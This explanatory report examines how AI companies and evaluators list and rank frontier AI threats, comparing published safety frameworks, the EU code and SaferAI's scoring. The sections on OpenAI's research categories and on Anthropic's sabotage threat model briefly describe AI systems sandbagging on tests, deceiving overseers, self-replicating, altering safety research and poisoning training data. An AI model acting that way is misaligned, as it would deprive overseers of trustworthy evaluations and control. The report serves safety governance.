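# Separating Idea Generation from Prioritization in Frontier AI Threat Modeling

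## What does it mean to separate listing threats from ranking them?

Threat modeling for frontier AI means describing in advance how the most capable AI models could contribute to serious harm. AI companies and outside evaluators use it to decide what to test a model for. They have to think of possible threats and choose the few that will get tests, staff and safeguards. Separating these tasks means first collecting threats without judging them (the listing stage), and only then comparing them and choosing (the ranking stage). In an ordinary meeting, people do both at once. Someone raises a threat, someone else objects that it is far-fetched, and the conversation moves on.

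Advocates of separation think that judging threats early shortens the list, and that no one will test a threat left off it. Critics worry that a long list takes time to rank and that people may rank it badly.

### The basic terms

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers change as AI improves. A general-purpose model can write code, answer chemistry questions and draft a contract, whereas older AI systems each did one job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI" in roughly this sense. California lawmakers wanted something measurable, so the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to broadly adaptable models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California’s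 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

Listing threats is harder for a general-purpose technology like AI because developers have to anticipate a far wider range of risks. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, contrasts this with nuclear power, which has a clearly defined use.

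A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could enable or cause severe harm, such as finding unknown flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. The same skill helps defenders repair the flaws, so a dangerous capability is often useful too. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was then preparing to release.

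A threat model connects a capability to a harm. It is an account of who or what could cause the harm, by which steps, and what an AI model would contribute. For cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum recommended in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that companies specify the attacker, the weakness, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated damage. A short invented example:

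> A criminal gang with little technical skill wants to extort money from a hospital. The hospital's remote-login software has a publicly known, unpatched flaw. The gang can already rent encryption software but can't turn the flaw into working attack code on its own, so it uses an AI model to write the code. The gang then breaks in, moves from machine to machine, encrypts the patient records and demands payment. The hospital cancels operations for two weeks.

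Evaluators can test the last sentence by checking whether the model writes working attack code for a known flaw, and whether people without training succeed more often with the model than without it. If the attacker is a state agency with its own programmers, the same capability adds much less, and evaluators would need to test for something else.

Companies set out what they will test for in a safety framework, a published policy for identifying, measuring and limiting severe risks from their models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most began as voluntary promises, but California's act now requires large frontier developers to publish one, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. Companies revise their policies often. For example, METR's online index, *Published company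 policies*, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical case. It commits the company to test for and guard against three "Tracked Categories" of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each category has capability thresholds at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. As Bengio and colleagues summarize them, a model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. A threat outside the tracked categories has no threshold, so the policy does not oblige the company to test for it.

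### The stages of risk management

Risk management outside AI already separates listing from ranking, at least in principle. The usual sequence is identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. *Risk management* (2021), the final draft of the field's vocabulary from the international standards body ISO, defines risk identification as the "process of finding, recognizing and describing risks". A note adds that this covers the sources of risk, the events, their causes and their potential consequences. The definition does not include how likely a risk is or whether anyone should act on it.

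Analysis, evaluation and mitigation follow identification. Analysis establishes how large each risk is, usually from its consequences and likelihood. ISO's *Risk management* (2009), an older edition of the general standard, describes evaluation as comparing the results of the analysis with criteria to determine whether a risk is acceptable or tolerable. Mitigation reduces the risks the organization will not accept. The NSW Government's *Risk Management Process*, written for agencies in the Australian state of New South Wales, gives questions for the first three stages: what can happen and why (identification), how bad and how likely it is (analysis), and whether that is acceptable (evaluation). The guide makes prioritizing part of evaluation. In these terms, the listing stage is identification, and the ranking stage is analysis and evaluation together.

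*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the boundaries overlap in practice, because many identification techniques also produce material for analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Describing the hospital attack, for example, means saying something about what happens to the hospital. The listing stage therefore has to allow some thought about consequences. The rule is only against dropping a threat, or leaving it unmentioned, because it seems unlikely or minor.

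Organizations also make some choices before they list threats. Ziosi and colleagues put a planning stage before identification, in which the organization sets the scope of the exercise and the criteria for acceptable risk. They note that this planning determines which kinds of impact get emphasis. For example, a company that limits the exercise to deliberate misuse excludes accidents from the start.

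The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wrote that the search for cyber risk scenarios typically begins with "the most severe potential outcomes", such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it means judging severity during the step meant to find threats. A harm that looks modest at first but grows through repetition or links between systems may never come up.

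### Two ways to lose a threat

A real threat can go untracked because nobody lists it. A textbook chapter, *The risk analysis process*, repeats a saying from the field, "what you have not identified, you cannot deal with". Later stages don't correct the omission, because analysts estimate likelihoods only for the risks already listed. The older ISO standard notes that residual risk, the risk that remains after mitigation, "can contain unidentified risk".

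A threat can also go untracked because people list it but rank it too low. *The Owner's Role in Project Risk Management* (National Academies, 2005) describes how ranking is usually done on large projects. The project director goes through the working list and sets aside the risks that "seem minor" and need no further attention. Some of these risks will seem minor only because nobody has studied them yet.

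Simple arithmetic shows how the two losses combine. Suppose there are 100 threats worth tracking. (The number is invented, and nobody knows the real one.) Listing finds 60 of them, and ranking correctly keeps 80% of those, so the company tracks 60 × 0.8 = 48. Of the 52 it misses, 40 were never on the list and 12 were on it and lost out. Now improve one stage at a time:

| | Threats listed | Share kept in ranking | Threats tracked | Never listed | Listed, then dropped |
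|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 80% | 48 | 40 | 12 |
| Perfect ranking | 60 | 100% | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Wider listing | 90 | 80% | 72 | 10 | 18 |

Even perfect ranking, which no one achieves, would raise the total to only 60 tracked threats. Wider listing with the same imperfect ranking raises it to 72. Because the shares multiply, each additional threat listed adds 0.8 of a tracked threat on average, while each percentage point of improvement in ranking adds 0.6.

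The result depends on the starting numbers. If the company listed 80 threats and kept 60% of them, it would again track 48, but improving the ranking would then help more than improving the listing. The arithmetic therefore shows only that if listing is the weak stage, work on ranking cannot make up for it, not that listing is the weak stage in AI companies.

The example also assumes that ranking gets no worse as the list grows. The gain from the wider list would vanish if ranking kept about 53% of the threats instead of 80%, because 90 × 0.53 is again 48. Below about 67%, the wider list would do less well than perfect ranking of the short one. Such a fall is easy to imagine, but whether it happens is an empirical question. The example also leaves out threats that are not worth tracking. A longer list contains more of them, and somebody has to read them all. Another textbook chapter, *Risk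 Identification*, accepts that unidentified risks go unmanaged but still warns that identifying as many as possible "can be a mistake". It recommends identifying the right risks, at a level of detail that suits analysis. That advice is reasonable for a builder who has put up forty similar bridges, but it is harder to follow for a new technology, where most of the problem is knowing which risks are the right ones.

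The losses also differ in a way the table doesn't show. A threat that people listed and then dropped can leave a written record, but a threat nobody thought of leaves none. Ziosi and colleagues describe the common practice of entering identified risks in a risk register, which should also record the scope, assumptions and methods behind it. An outsider can read the register and object, and the company can reopen an entry when a new model arrives.

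When people list and rank in the same conversation, much of this advantage disappears. An expert who thinks of a threat, judges it silly and says nothing has ranked it, but the record doesn't show that anyone thought of it. Published policies have the same problem. The Frontier Model Forum observed that company frameworks generally set no thresholds for help to highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, although these attackers may be capable of the greatest harm. It suggested possible reasons for giving them less weight, including that they may gain less from the tools. Readers can't tell from the thresholds alone whether a given company considered this threat and set it aside or never considered it.

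### Osborn's rule and Shostack's warning

Holding back judgement while generating ideas is a much older practice than AI safety. Its best-known advocate was Alex Osborn, an American advertising executive who developed group "brainstorming" at his agency and popularized it in *Your Creative Power* (1948) and *Applied Imagination* (1953). He told participants to produce as many ideas as they could, welcome wild ones, build on each other's and, above all, save criticism for later, a rule known as deferred judgement. Osborn compared the usual meeting, where people propose and criticize ideas at the same time, to running hot and cold water from one tap at once, which gives only lukewarm water. Writers on creativity now often call the generating phase divergent and the selecting phase convergent.

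Osborn worked in advertising, where an agency needs one excellent slogan and isn't harmed by the others it never thought of. A company listing threats needs broad coverage, because a threat it misses may be the one that causes harm. Deferring judgement is therefore arguably more justified in safety work than in advertising, provided that it helps people produce more ideas, as Osborn believed. Psychologists began testing that belief in the late 1950s.

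Adam Shostack, a security consultant who wrote a widely used textbook on threat modeling for software, reached a similar position from practice. In *Focus on high priority threats(?)*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he reports that the call to concentrate on high-priority threats was practically a refrain at a National Academies forum meeting on securing AI systems. He accepts the need for speed but finds the call worrying and possibly dangerous. Because of availability bias, people may judge the threats that come to mind first to be likelier or more important, and so prioritize them. There is also a risk of premature convergence, where people stop exploring possibilities once they have a few serious-looking threats, or once those threats seem to use up the budget for repairs. Shostack adds that when the ranking is implicit, people can misjudge likelihood or impact and never return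 to the threats they ignored.

Shostack's remedy is to treat "what can go wrong" and "what are we going to do about it" as separate questions, and to make prioritizing part of the second. He disagrees with Osborn about how to answer the first. Shostack considers brainstorming one of the weaker methods and prefers to walk through a diagram of the system with a checklist of attack types, so that the search does not depend on what occurs to people. A group can therefore separate listing from ranking without using free association, by holding back judgement while it works through a rigid list of prompts.

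Shostack also asks whose priorities a ranking serves. He notes that much academic work on the security of language models has dealt with theft of the models, which is a priority for the companies that build them but perhaps matters less than a model helping someone plan a mass shooting. A long and open list would at least show both threats to the people doing the ranking, though it would not settle which matters more.

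The post is a practitioner's argument and contains no measurements. Shostack wants researchers to measure how consistently different people rank the same threats, and how consistently one person ranks them over time. He also recognizes that a ranking is hard to check against events. If a company builds a defence against its top threat and the attack never comes, the defence may have worked, or the threat may not have deserved to be ranked first.

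## How do AI companies and evaluators choose which dangerous capabilities to track?

AI companies mostly choose which dangerous capabilities to track in one continuous process. Staff and outside experts look for ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, study some of them in detail, and set thresholds for the few that meet certain criteria. The companies publish the categories they choose, and some publish the criteria too. None of the policies described below includes the longer list of threats the company considered.

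Companies track similar capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum reported in June 2025 that all its members covered at least two of the same three domains. These were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour, where a model acts against human intentions or rapidly improves itself. This agreement is some evidence that these are the right threats, but it is weaker than it would be if the twelve companies had written their lists independently. The companies read each other's policies, and OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its own criteria.

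### How companies look for threats

According to the Forum, the search usually begins with preliminary investigations and conversations with experts. Analysts can work backwards from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that sets off a financial crisis, and ask how a model might help bring it about. They can also work forwards from models' capabilities, asking how someone might misuse them or how they might cause harm by accident. The Forum recommends combining the two approaches. Working backwards finds only routes to catastrophes that somebody has already imagined, and working forwards depends on knowing what the model can do.

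Researchers then look more closely at the promising areas. They may forecast when a capability will arrive, survey specialists, hold workshops, act out a crisis in a tabletop exercise or study how earlier technologies caused harm. They aim to narrow a broad fear to specific pathways. For example, "chemical and biological weapons" might become "people with low or moderate skill make a known chemical weapon" and "highly skilled people develop a novel biological one". The resulting threat model is detailed enough to build tests from.

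Before any of this detailed work, analysts run preliminary investigations to find severe risks "worth deeper examination". They therefore decide which ideas deserve study when they know least about them. The Forum does not explain how they decide or whether they keep a record of the ideas they drop.

Meta's process is the clearest example of working backwards from outcomes to capabilities. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by SaferAI, an organization that assesses AI companies' risk management. Meta first names the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. It then writes threat scenarios for each outcome and gives examples of capabilities that would enable each scenario. One outcome is a fully automated break-in to a large company's well-protected network. In the matching scenario, an attacker uses a model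 to steal trade secrets or demand a ransom, spending much less than criminals charge for such services. The example capability is solving complex hacking-competition challenges at a professional level.

Under this method, a capability that leads to none of the named outcomes has no scenario, and so no test. Meta addresses this by holding periodic threat modeling exercises and workshops with experts, which can add outcomes or new risk domains. If they do, Meta commits to designing new tests. Few other companies describe a listing activity of this kind. However, Stelling and colleagues found the details sparse. Meta writes that the format may vary, and it does not state how often the exercises take place.

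OpenAI calls its method a "holistic risk assessment". It draws on its own research and, where it considers this appropriate, on academics, independent specialists, industry bodies and the US government. OpenAI does not set out the steps. The assessment ends with a judgement on whether a capability "presents a real risk of severe harm", and OpenAI decides whether to monitor the capability only after that. This one assessment combines what ISO calls identification, analysis and evaluation. A capability that someone raised but OpenAI dismissed would not appear in the published framework.

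Google comes closer to describing separate steps. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) makes "risk identification" the first part of the company's risk management process. Google considers "a wide range of risks", drawing on the features of its models, internal expertise, outside research and internal risk taxonomies. Such a taxonomy is roughly what a good listing stage would produce, though the framework does not include it. The identification step also includes selection, because staff analyse the risks they find to determine which "could be significant or severe".

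Google tracks CBRN, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a fourth domain that combines automated AI research with misalignment (a model acting on goals or tendencies its developers did not intend). It has written scenarios and capability levels for each domain. It says it continues to look for other domains and will update its approach "as appropriate".

### The criteria for selection

The Forum, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published criteria for deciding which threats get special treatment. Anthropic's are in an appendix to its *Risk Report* (2026), the February edition of an assessment it now publishes every three to six months. The criteria overlap, but they differ in ways that affect which threats qualify.

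| | Frontier Model Forum | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | Severe and large-scale, for example tens of billions of dollars in damage | *Severe:* death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | High potential damage combined with high likelihood |
| Route to the harm | A credible pathway, even if the event is unlikely | *Plausible:* an identifiable causal pathway | A scenario that survives a check against historical cases |
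| What AI adds | More than an equally effective substitute for existing tools | *Net new:* out of reach at that scale or cost, or for that attacker, with tools from about 2021 | A clear role beyond other technologies and background conditions |
| Speed and reversibility | Instantaneous or potentially irreversible | *Instantaneous or irremediable:* felt at once, or without a feasible remedy | More weight if early warning signs are hard to get |
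| Ability to test | No criterion | *Measurable:* tests can closely track the potential for harm | No criterion |
| Help with other threats | No criterion | No criterion | More weight if work on it helps with other priority threats |

A capability has to meet all five of OpenAI's criteria to become a tracked category. Anthropic weighs its considerations against each other, so a threat that does poorly on one can still be a priority.

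The Forum, OpenAI and Anthropic treat likelihood differently. The Forum explicitly allows unlikely events if they would be catastrophic, and OpenAI asks only for a plausible route. Anthropic wants both high damage and high likelihood. It explains this in its report using "expected" damages, which are each possible harm's probability multiplied by its size, added up over all the harms. With invented figures, a 1-in-1,000 chance of $1 trillion in damage has an expected cost of $1 billion, the same as a 1-in-10 chance of $10 billion. Anthropic sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damages and sometimes reasons informally.

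Anthropic applies this reasoning to sabotage, in which a model misuses its access inside an organization, for example by altering the results of safety research. Sabotage may do little damage in itself, but it could make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic reasons that if sabotage raised the probability of such a catastrophe by half, say from 2% to 3%, its expected harm would be about half that of the catastrophe itself, which is enough to make it a priority. The argument is clear and easy to dispute, which is an advantage over an unexplained ranking, but it relies on a guess about how much sabotage would raise the probability.

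Measurability is the only one of OpenAI's five criteria that concerns the state of testing rather than the threat. The criterion is practical because a capability threshold is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has reached it. But under this rule, OpenAI would not track a dangerous capability that is hard to test, however severe the harm.

OpenAI partly solves this with a second list, its "Research Categories", for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria. There are five:

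- **Long-range autonomy:** carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.
- **Sandbagging:** performing differently in safety tests from how the model would perform in real use.
- **Autonomous replication and adaptation:** surviving, copying itself and acquiring resources.
- **Undermining safeguards:** acting against the protections placed on the model, for example by deceiving its overseers.
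- **Nuclear and radiological:** helping someone create a nuclear or radiological threat.

OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for these areas and to share summaries where feasible. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, receives periodic reviews and considers whether to recommend changes. This second list is useful because it lets outsiders see that OpenAI considered these five threats and how it proposes to respond to each, though they still can't see which threats were left off both lists.

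Anthropic does not formally require that a capability be measurable, but ease of testing affects what it evaluates. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since July, has a threshold for models that could automate research in fields where fast progress might threaten international security. Its examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, the company's evaluations cover only AI research, partly because this is "more tractable to assess" and partly because faster AI research could bring all the other threats sooner.

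A capability can also stop being measurable. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer captured increases in its models' capabilities. This made the company less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model. If OpenAI applied its measurability criterion literally, a capability could stop qualifying for tracking because models had become too good for the tests, though OpenAI surely doesn't intend this.

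Several of the criteria favour threats with evidence behind them. Anthropic gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. The Forum tells developers to allow for realistic advances in capability without becoming "overly speculative". Both are sensible precautions against listing far-fetched threats, but they could put an unfamiliar threat at a disadvantage. OpenAI's fifth criterion instead excludes harms that build up slowly and that society could still repair, however large they are.

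Companies may still work on problems that their safety frameworks exclude. Anthropic lists research on child safety, political bias, self-harm and effects on jobs, all outside its Risk Reports. It says that concentrating on a few catastrophic risks develops strong safeguards better than "spreading ourselves thin". This is the main argument for tracking only a few threats, and it is a good one, but it doesn't determine how many a company should consider before choosing them.

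### How the list changes with the definition of harm

OpenAI has two frameworks with different lists. The second, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. OpenAI describes the assessment behind it in nearly the same words, again calling it "holistic". However, the legal definition of serious harm is much wider. It includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

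Under the wider definition, OpenAI addresses four categories: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Harmful manipulation, which includes election interference and other influence operations, is neither a tracked nor a research category in the *Preparedness Framework*. Nuclear and radiological threats are only a research category there, but the legal framework includes them under CBRN. The company had clearly thought of all these threats, and whether it listed them depended on its bar for inclusion. Ziosi and colleagues would place the choice of that bar in the planning stage, before identification begins.

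Being on the list does not guarantee that a capability will be tested, either. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring a model after release often works better than evaluating it beforehand. This is reasonable for influence operations, which depend on how many people see the messages and what they do next. As a result, manipulation has no capability tiers like those OpenAI sets for the other three categories.

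Google's framework previously centred on "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026, version 3.1 added "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant risks that may appear earlier. So far these cover CBRN, and automated research and misalignment. The new levels cover weaker versions of threats already on Google's list, and the four domains are unchanged.

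### What Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic is now unusually open about its selection. Under the current policy, every Risk Report must state the criteria for deciding which catastrophic risks to assess, and must cover at least four threats:

- production of known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- production of novel ones
- misaligned AI in high-stakes settings
- automated research in key domains

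The policy contains no matching requirement to name the threats that the company considered and rejected.

According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, the August 2026 report groups these into three threat models, combining the two kinds of weapons production. In *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds it odd that cyberattacks are not included. He believes they were left out because they are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks that in practice the company needs to deal with them.

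Anthropic has considered cyberattacks. In a proposal for regulating AI developers, it names offensive cyber operations as one of four categories of catastrophic risk to prioritize. Its misuse investigators also watch for them, and its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* covers seven areas of harm, including cyber operations, surveillance, fraud and conventional weapons. Leaving cyberattacks out of the Risk Report was therefore a ranking decision. It rests on a strict definition in Anthropic's policy, which reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Outsiders can recognize this decision only because Anthropic publishes so many other documents about cyber risk.

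Companies also choose what each threat model includes, and this choice is harder to see. In February, Anthropic wrote that sabotage might happen if a model pursued dangerous goals persistently, pursued them only in some situations, or made "more innocent mistakes" where the stakes are high. Mowshowitz reports that by August the corresponding scenario explicitly excluded sloppy code and honest mistakes. Anthropic had also renamed the threat model from "sabotage" to "misalignment in high-stakes settings". Mowshowitz has a similar worry about the threshold for novel biological weapons, which Anthropic revised in May 2026 to focus on whether a model can replace scarce human experts. He considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that path.

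Mowshowitz's broader concern is that people will treat three carefully worked-out threat models as if they covered all threats. For misalignment, Anthropic examines eight specific pathways, such as planting hidden flaws in code or poisoning the training data of future models, and argues that this is sufficient. Mowshowitz finds the list plausible but disagrees that it is enough. A company's success against eight dangers it has prepared for is poor evidence about one it hasn't thought of. He compares the problem to testing a system on examples that its designers had already seen.

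The comparison seems statistically right to me, but it needs care here because some defences work against many threats. For example, restricting what a model can access blocks many kinds of sabotage, including some that nobody has listed. Anthropic similarly says that safeguards built for a few threats are often "partially generalizable". Determining how far they generalize requires empirical evidence, which a list of pathways doesn't provide.

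### What outside evaluators choose

Outside evaluators can find weaknesses in a company's reasoning, but someone else has often chosen the subject they examine. For example, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low in its February report. METR, which had access to some unpublished material, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this rating.

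Reviewing one section is a valuable check on the company's argument, but it gives the reviewer no reason to ask which sections are missing.

Government evaluators work within a remit that ministers set. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This decision removed those subjects from consideration before the institute's researchers could compare them with others.

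### The European Union's procedure

The European Union has the clearest official separation of listing from selection. It comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but, as Stelling and colleagues explain, companies can use it to demonstrate that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's measure on identifying "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, has four parts:

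1. **Compile a list.** The company lists risks that could stem from its model and could be systemic. It starts from broad types of risk: to public health, to safety, to public security, to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. It also considers information about similar models and past incidents.
2. **Analyse the list.** It examines the nature of each risk, such as how quickly the harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it. It also looks at the sources of the risk, such as the model's capabilities and tendencies.
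3. **Select.** On the basis of this analysis, it identifies which of the listed risks are systemic risks from its model.
4. **Add four specified risks.** Whatever the earlier steps produce, the company must include CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

The company then develops scenarios for the risks it has identified.

This order has two advantages over a single overall judgement. Starting from a type of risk, such as risks to fundamental rights, leads people to consider harms they would not think of by imagining terrorist attacks. Because the four specified risks are compulsory, a company cannot justify leaving out threats that regulators already take seriously.

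The separation is incomplete, though, because a risk must look potentially systemic to be listed, which requires some judgement of its size. The code also doesn't specify how long the list should be, who should contribute, or whether they should hold back criticism while compiling it. A company could therefore satisfy the wording with a short meeting instead of a wide search.

Judging by the public frameworks, the compulsory part seems to have had more effect than the open-ended part. OpenAI's four legal categories are the four specified risks. Google's four domains match them closely, with automated research and misalignment in place of loss of control. Neither company names a fifth, either because they compiled long lists of candidates and found nothing else that qualified, or because they treated the four as complete. Neither framework includes such a list, so readers can't tell which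 explanation is right.

### How SaferAI scored the written policies

The most detailed comparison of these policies is SaferAI's December 2025 study. Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. The companies ranged from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to smaller developers such as Cohere and Magic.

The researchers used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Each company scored from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard) on each criterion. A score of 25% meant that the framework partially addressed the criterion with limited information, and 50% meant a structured approach with important gaps.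 One researcher scored most of the criteria and another scored governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores.

Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. On risk identification, the median was 16%, and OpenAI scored highest at 32%. A company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would have scored 47%, still well short of the researchers' standard.

The companies scored especially poorly on finding unknown risks. The criterion was a commitment to open-ended red-teaming (probing a model for harmful behaviour without a fixed list of what to look for) or to an alternative process. Nine companies scored 0%, and the other three scored 10%. Amazon and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, indicated that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks". None of the twelve described a deliberate effort to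 discover new categories of risk.

The weakness seems to result partly from OpenAI dropping an earlier commitment. Its first framework, from 2023, included a workstream for identifying new categories of risk and acknowledged that its existing categories were "almost certainly not exhaustive". Stelling and colleagues found no equivalent commitment in the later version.

Most of the twelve companies covered two to four domains, but only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for documenting why they left others out. OpenAI and Meta published criteria for including threats but did not show which criteria the excluded threats failed. Cohere set aside nuclear and radiological risks and self-replicating AI, arguing that research on whether such capabilities would arise and cause real harm was still immature. A critic could reply that immature research is a reason to investigate a threat, and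 that a company that waits for good evidence will always start late.

The ranking stage was also hard to follow. Some companies described how they score risks. NVIDIA, for example, multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, and Cohere rates harms from low to very high. But no company had published severity or probability scores for its risk models, which describe step by step how a harm would come about. Such models were rare. The researchers singled out xAI for listing five concrete steps in developing a biological or chemical weapon with AI. Without scores, readers can't check whether a company tracks one scenario instead of another because it is more likely or more severe, or because it is easier to test.

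These results describe written promises. Stelling and colleagues excluded research papers and the reports that companies publish with new models, because these may describe something a company did only once. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 paper but received no credit for it. Scores can therefore differ from practice. A company with a brief policy would score badly even if its private process were thorough, and a company that promised a great deal would score well even if it did little. A score of 0% on unknown risks means that the company has not publicly committed to searching for them, though its staff may still do so.

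The scores also depend on the researchers' standard. The criteria come from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, and the team chose the weights. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which finished third overall. The researchers disclose this, and they publish the reasoning behind every score, so readers can dispute individual scores. Small differences between companies probably mean little, but only a very different reading of the documents would turn twelve scores between 0% and 10% into a good result.

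However, a few companies do some listing of new risks after a model's release, which the study scored separately under risk treatment. Meta and Cohere scored 50% on having a process for finding these risks, Meta because of its exercises and workshops. Nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Meta also scored 75% for feeding new risks back into its assessments. But a threat first discovered in use may already have caused harm.

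Several companies have published new documents since the study assessed them. The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and the 2026 rewrite added a requirement to publish criteria for choosing threat models. The February Risk Report also explains why each included threat is a priority and gives each an overall rating in words, such as "very low but not negligible". Google promises to keep looking for further domains in the April 2026 version of its policy, which also came out after the study, but gives no schedule or method.

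OpenAI states in its legal framework that it estimates the severity and probability of harm for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, but it gives no figures. These documents partly explain how the companies rank threats. None of them commits a company to collecting threats before judging them, or to publishing the ones it rejects.

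## Were past surprises never listed, or listed and set aside?

Companies don't publish the threats they reject, so outsiders who want to know why a company missed something have to look for older documents that mention it. The table covers threats that became news between 2025 and 2026. It lists dependence on chatbots separately from delusions among chatbot users because the evidence for them differs.

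| Threat | Earliest mention found | Place in the safety frameworks | What happened | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion and manipulation | OpenAI's framework, December 2023 | OpenAI tracked it until April 2025 | Google added it in September 2025, and OpenAI restored it in a legal document in May 2026 | Listed, then set aside |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Research survey, December 2021 | Outside OpenAI's framework, though its researchers were studying it | A flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025, then state lawsuits in 2026 | Listed, then set aside |
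| Delusions among chatbot users | None before 2025 | Not clearly covered | The same lawsuits | Open |
| Weaknesses in cryptography | Anthropic's research post, July 2026 | Inside OpenAI's cyber category, but not named | Company tests found weaknesses, announced in December 2026 | Open, and perhaps no loss |

The method favours the answer "listed", because one dated document proves that somebody listed a threat, but no number of documents can prove that nobody did. A warning in a company's own report shows that the company knew about the threat, whereas one in a research paper shows only that it could have known.

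### How OpenAI's list changed

In the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI (2023) tracked four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion, and model autonomy. The last included a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself, and do AI research. The company had looked for the smallest set of "tripwires" that would cover any catastrophe it could reasonably envision.

OpenAI also promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", categories of catastrophic risk it had not yet identified. The Preparedness team, which also ran the tests, was supposed to do this by following new research and watching for misuse of OpenAI's models. If the team thought the framework needed a new category, it had to draft the wording and summarize the evidence for and against. The Safety Advisory Group would then assess the case and the company's leadership would decide, though the board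 could overrule that decision.

This commitment was stronger than any that SaferAI later found in the twelve frameworks it studied, but it did not fully separate listing from ranking. A new category reached the advisory group together with an argument for tracking it, and the framework did not require the team to list the candidates it had rejected.

In version 2, dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI made four changes to this arrangement:

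- **Persuasion** left the framework. OpenAI wrote that it did not fit the criteria, which require severe harm, and that many of the problems need solutions at the level of society.
- **Nuclear and radiological threats** moved to the research list. Building a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge and material that is hard to get, and OpenAI argued that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting.
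- **Model autonomy** became three categories. Self-improvement stayed on the tracked list, while long-range autonomy and autonomous replication moved to the research list.
- **The search for unknown unknowns** disappeared. OpenAI now promised to review its tracked categories periodically, or when it learned something significant.

OpenAI explained the first three changes but not the fourth. Its change log has twelve entries, including one about giving safety drills lower priority, and none mentions the search. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, the company described the new version as having a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

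It is hard to tell what OpenAI lost by dropping the commitment. Two of the research categories in version 2, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, were not categories in 2023, so the company added to its list in those sixteen months. OpenAI doesn't say whether the search for unknown unknowns led to these additions. The search may also continue without a public promise.

### Persuasion and manipulation

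OpenAI had defined risk levels for persuasion before dropping the category. In 2023 it defined "Medium" as being as persuasive as ordinary human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper. "High" meant matching someone able to change opinion across a country, and "Critical" meant being able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI could not release a model that still rated "High" after safeguards. Version 2 removed that restriction for persuasion, although the company kept its ban on political manipulation and continued to investigate influence operations.

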